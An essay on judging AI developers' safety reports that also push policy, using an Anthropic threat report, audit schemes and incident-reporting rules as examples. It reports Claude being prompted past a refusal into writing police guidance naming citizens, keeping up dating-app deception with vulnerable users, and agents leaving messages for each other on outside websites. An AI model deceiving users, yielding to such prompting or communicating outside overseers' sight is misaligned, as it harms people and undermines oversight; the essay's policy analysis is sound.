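A law would also bind competitors, which might make Anthropic more willing to accept a long wait. In November it introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, while Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days.

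## How to weigh a safety report that also argues for a policy

Legislators usually have to vote before anyone has audited a company's claims. They have the company's report and often its proposal for a law. They can still learn a good deal from the report by examining its claims one by one.

### Taking a report apart

Suppose a developer reports that 40 accounts asked its model for help making nerve agents. The developer concludes that terrorists are turning to AI for chemical weapons, and it asks Congress to make every AI company check its users' identities.

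A careful reader would first separate these statements. The 40 accounts are an observation. The claim about terrorists is an interpretation, since some of the accounts may have belonged to students, novelists or people testing the safeguards. The identity checks are a policy. The observation could be correct even if the interpretation is wrong, and both could be correct even if the policy is a bad idea.

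The reader should then ask whether anyone else could check the observation. Readers have only the company's word for it unless the company gave the messages to the police or an outside evaluator, who could catch an exaggeration.

What the company left out also matters. Forty accounts would be alarming out of 10,000 but much less so out of 500 million. Readers would want to know how many accounts had asked the year before, and whether the model answered.

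A finding such as "our filters blocked all 40 test requests" is good advertising for the company. The company is unlikely to make up a finding that hurts it, such as "the model gave usable answers to 12 of the 40 requests."

The policy a safety report recommends may follow from its findings or only from the company's interests. Identity checks, for example, make sense if the dangerous users were anonymous, but would do little if they had stolen other people's accounts. Requiring these checks would also shut out open-weight developers, who cannot control copies of their models, so a company that competes with them might want the checks for that reason.

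### How far publication should change a reader's mind

A reader can put rough numbers on the difference between flattering and embarrassing claims. The *likelihood ratio* of a published claim is the probability that the company would publish it if it were true, divided by the probability that the company would publish it if it were false. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 1,000 claims would flatter a company and 300 of them are true, so a reader starts out 30 per cent confident in any one of them. If the company publishes 90 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, it publishes 270 true claims and 560 false ones. Since 270 of the 830 published claims are true, seeing a claim published should raise the reader's confidence in it only to about 33 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1.

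Now suppose the claims embarrass the company, so it would publish only 40 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. Out of 300 true claims and 700 false ones, it publishes 120 true and 35 false, so the reader's confidence in a published claim should rise from 30 to about 77 per cent. The company publishes fewer true claims of this kind, but the reader learns much more from each.

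The reader has to guess these probabilities, and a supporter of the company will guess differently from a critic. But they would at least be arguing about the specific question of how often this company would publish such a claim if it were false. Checkable details should lower that probability, because they make a false claim riskier to publish.

### Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is 154 pages long and covers seven kinds of misuse. The table gives a main claim for each.

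| Subject | Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A Russian-speaking operator used automated AI workflows against more than 20 organisations | Claude's logs; malware names; Microsoft's earlier account of the method | What the operator could have done without AI |
| Influence operations | A French advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites | Logs; website addresses; matching social media accounts | Who paid for the work |
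| Surveillance | A consultant built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Logs of the design work | Outside evidence of the system in use |
| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software and test-fired a rocket | The group's questions to Claude about why the test failed | Outside confirmation of the test |
| Biology | Scientists in five cases used Claude for research that could also help to make weapons | Logs; account records | Names of institutions and countries; evidence of intent to harm |
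| Fraud | More than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Logs; names of apps and servers | How much money the users lost |
| Distillation | Seven Chinese laboratories trained models on Claude's answers, and Alibaba alone collected over 151 million exchanges | Account records; a US government advisory | A way for outsiders to trace the accounts to the laboratories |

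Anthropic often states how confident it is in its claims. For example, it has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but only low confidence that a contractor, rather than Chinese state security itself, was recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. These confidence levels help readers weigh its observations, though outsiders still cannot see most of the logs behind them.

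Anthropic's broadest interpretation is that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. CyberScoop opened its story with a version of this claim, while Reuters more cautiously described "alleged malicious uses" of Claude. The best evidence is the case of a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations, but Anthropic cannot show how many the activist would have breached without Claude. Some other cases support the claim less well. The Russian-speaking operator's methods matched those of a known state espionage group, which presumably had skilled people already. One member of a Chinese hacking group was a computing student who had interned at a security company.

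Because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, they cannot establish a trend. An earlier Anthropic study used a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026), attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The study is better evidence of a trend than a few notable cases, but it leaves out banned accounts on which Anthropic had too little detail and everyone the company failed to catch. If Anthropic improved its detection of complex attacks during the year, its records would show more of them even if criminals had not changed their behaviour.

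### Admissions and advertisements

The most believable parts of the report are those that embarrass Anthropic. Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Another Chinese security office used it for similar work over many sessions without intervention. On the dating apps, Claude kept up the deception in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness.

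Other findings are more flattering to Anthropic. It writes that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, because the safeguards were too strong. Zhipu's staff supposedly switched to an older Claude model and a US competitor's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This may well be true, but Anthropic would have been glad to publish it whether or not it was, so publication alone is weak evidence that it is.

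The distillation chapter has more outside support than most of the report. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that three US security agencies had earlier accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. Five of the six are also among the seven companies in Anthropic's report. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The agencies' agreement is some evidence for Anthropic's account, but they may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in getting governments to act against cheaper competitors.

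The report partly addresses Sarah Shoker's complaint that the companies avoid talking about surveillance and warfare, since it has 30 pages on surveillance and 18 on conventional weapons. But it covers only uses that broke Anthropic's rules. It would not include military work that a government did using Claude with Anthropic's permission, though such work is closer to what Shoker had in mind.

### Does the policy follow?

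Anthropic draws its clearest policy conclusion from the biology cases. It thinks "the only safe way" to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, in which a company verifies who its users are and keeps enough data to spot misuse.

The five cases partly support verifying who customers are and keeping more of their data. In two of them, Anthropic's filter largely allowed research on venoms and toxins by design, because the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison. A filter applied only to the question cannot distinguish between these aims, so it makes sense to look at who is asking. But Anthropic also describes a banned operator who regained access within days and later registered under new identities, and a criminal who hijacked other people's identity checks. Verification would have to work much better than the controls these people already evade.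 Keeping more data would also reduce the privacy of legitimate customers, some of whom now pay for services that store nothing.

The banned operator's service also sent questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them. So if only one company verified its users, some of the danger would move to other models, which is an argument for requiring every developer to verify users. Such a rule would suit Anthropic, because its open-weight rivals could not comply. A legislator could accept the evidence and still choose a narrower rule that requires all developers to test whether their models give dangerous biological help, and requires verification only for models that do.

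The report's evidence supports Amodei's proposed slowdown less directly. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Training the next model more slowly would not have stopped this misuse, but better monitoring of existing models might have. Amodei could reply that today's misuse indicates what people would attempt with a stronger model. That prediction is reasonable, but the report gives it only limited support on bioterrorism. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats" from Claude.

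The report is still useful to people who reject both policies. Security teams can search their networks for the malware and server addresses it lists. Businesses can learn that criminals steal API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use an AI model at the company's expense. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Legislators can learn from the Malian case that banning an account does not undo what its owner has built, because the surveillance system runs on local models that Anthropic cannot switch off.

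Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Readers could not get this sense of proportion from the five biology cases.

### Fixed templates

Few legislators have time to read 154 pages this way. A law could help them by requiring every developer to answer the same questions, including which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how many attempts it made. The law could also require developers to list their tests before running them, so that anyone could see which results were missing.

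In medicine, a 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and post the results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had met the deadline for only about 41 per cent of the trials due, and had posted results, on time or late, for about 64 per cent. The record is poor, but the researchers could measure it only because sponsors had registered the trials in advance.

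The main objection to a template is that companies may fill it in and stop thinking. Its designers also cannot foresee every danger. A template written in early 2026 would probably not have asked whether a company's agents were leaving messages for each other on outside websites. An open-ended question about unexpected behaviour would help, though a company could answer it vaguely.

### A duty to report failures

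SB 53 already requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a broader duty could include near misses and break-ins that hurt nobody. It would also make a company's silence more informative. In the invented example of embarrassing claims, the company stays silent about 180 of the 300 true claims and 665 of the 700 false ones, so its silence should lower the reader's confidence that a claim is true from 30 per cent to about 21 per cent. If the law made it publish 90 per cent of the true claims, its silence should lower that confidence to about 4 per cent.

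Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise those who promptly report unintentional violations. NASA has received well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot be used to measure how common mistakes are, but they indicate that people will disclose errors if disclosure protects them.

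A company that must report every failure it finds has a reason not to look. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by searching its old test runs, which a less careful company might prefer not to do. Legislators would therefore need to require regular searches as well as reports, and to penalize failures much less when a company discloses them promptly than when it hides them.

### Licensed or assigned auditors

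California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, and the federal FRONTIER Act, still pending, would use outside verification organisations. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how SB 813 would work, as the bill stood in April. A state commission would license organisations to verify AI companies, and verified companies could get some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary, so the most careless company might never be audited.

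Licensing keeps out unqualified auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient licensed one. A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

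This is unusually good evidence, though smoke is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Random assignment also works less well if there are few qualified auditors and all hope for future work from the same companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

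Even an independent inspection body can be compromised. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the US audit regulator planned to inspect. A former employee of the regulator had brought some of the information when he joined the firm. AI has far fewer experts than accounting, so waiting periods between working for an inspector and working for a company it inspects would be more important, but also harder to enforce without leaving posts empty.

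The effect of an audit requirement also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* argues that a weak standard for the businesses that adapt an AI system backfires because the system's developer can spend less on safety, knowing that those businesses must meet the standard anyway. Requiring hospitals to audit an AI system while exempting its developer might have a similar result.

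### Supervised self-regulation

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, would rather give AI companies a formal role. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject or change FINRA's rules. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the commission has 60 days to reverse them.

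An AI version could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that every major frontier developer except xAI had joined by April. A new federal agency would approve its rules, and independent directors would sit on its board alongside the companies. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further results before release, and the forum could suspend the model if the developer released it without them. Safety staff from competing companies would help write the audit rules. They would probably notice a suspicious gap in a competitor's report sooner than a government official. Congress could let them cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

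The record of self-regulation in finance is mixed, and in two prominent cases reform came only after investors had lost money. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high at investors' expense. The industry's own regulator, a predecessor of FINRA, had not stopped them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later required more outsiders on its board. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after Bernie Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, had run an enormous fraud for years.

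Thomas concedes that an AI body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors and a government agency willing to intervene. He worries less that the members would exclude new competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This addresses the concern about fees, but a board of closed-model companies might still write rules, such as constant monitoring of use, that open-weight developers cannot follow however much they spend.

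### Publicly funded testing

A public laboratory can choose its own tests and publish results without depending on companies for business. The US government has crash-tested cars since the late 1970s. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers cannot supply specially prepared ones, and it publishes star ratings. By the mid-2000s nearly every car earned four or five stars for frontal crashes. Cars had become safer, but buyers could no longer learn much from the ratings, and the government introduced harder tests for 2011 models.

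AI tests would need updating much more often. A public laboratory also could not buy an unreleased model, so it would need a legal right of access. Public funding would protect the laboratory from the companies' influence but leave it open to political interference, as happened when the Trump administration reportedly stopped much of CAISI's work. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the laboratory through a fixed levy on frontier developers and giving its director a protected term.

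A public laboratory could rerun a small random sample of the tests in each private audit, as the second team did in Gujarat, rather than test everything itself. It would not tell the auditors in advance which tests it would choose.
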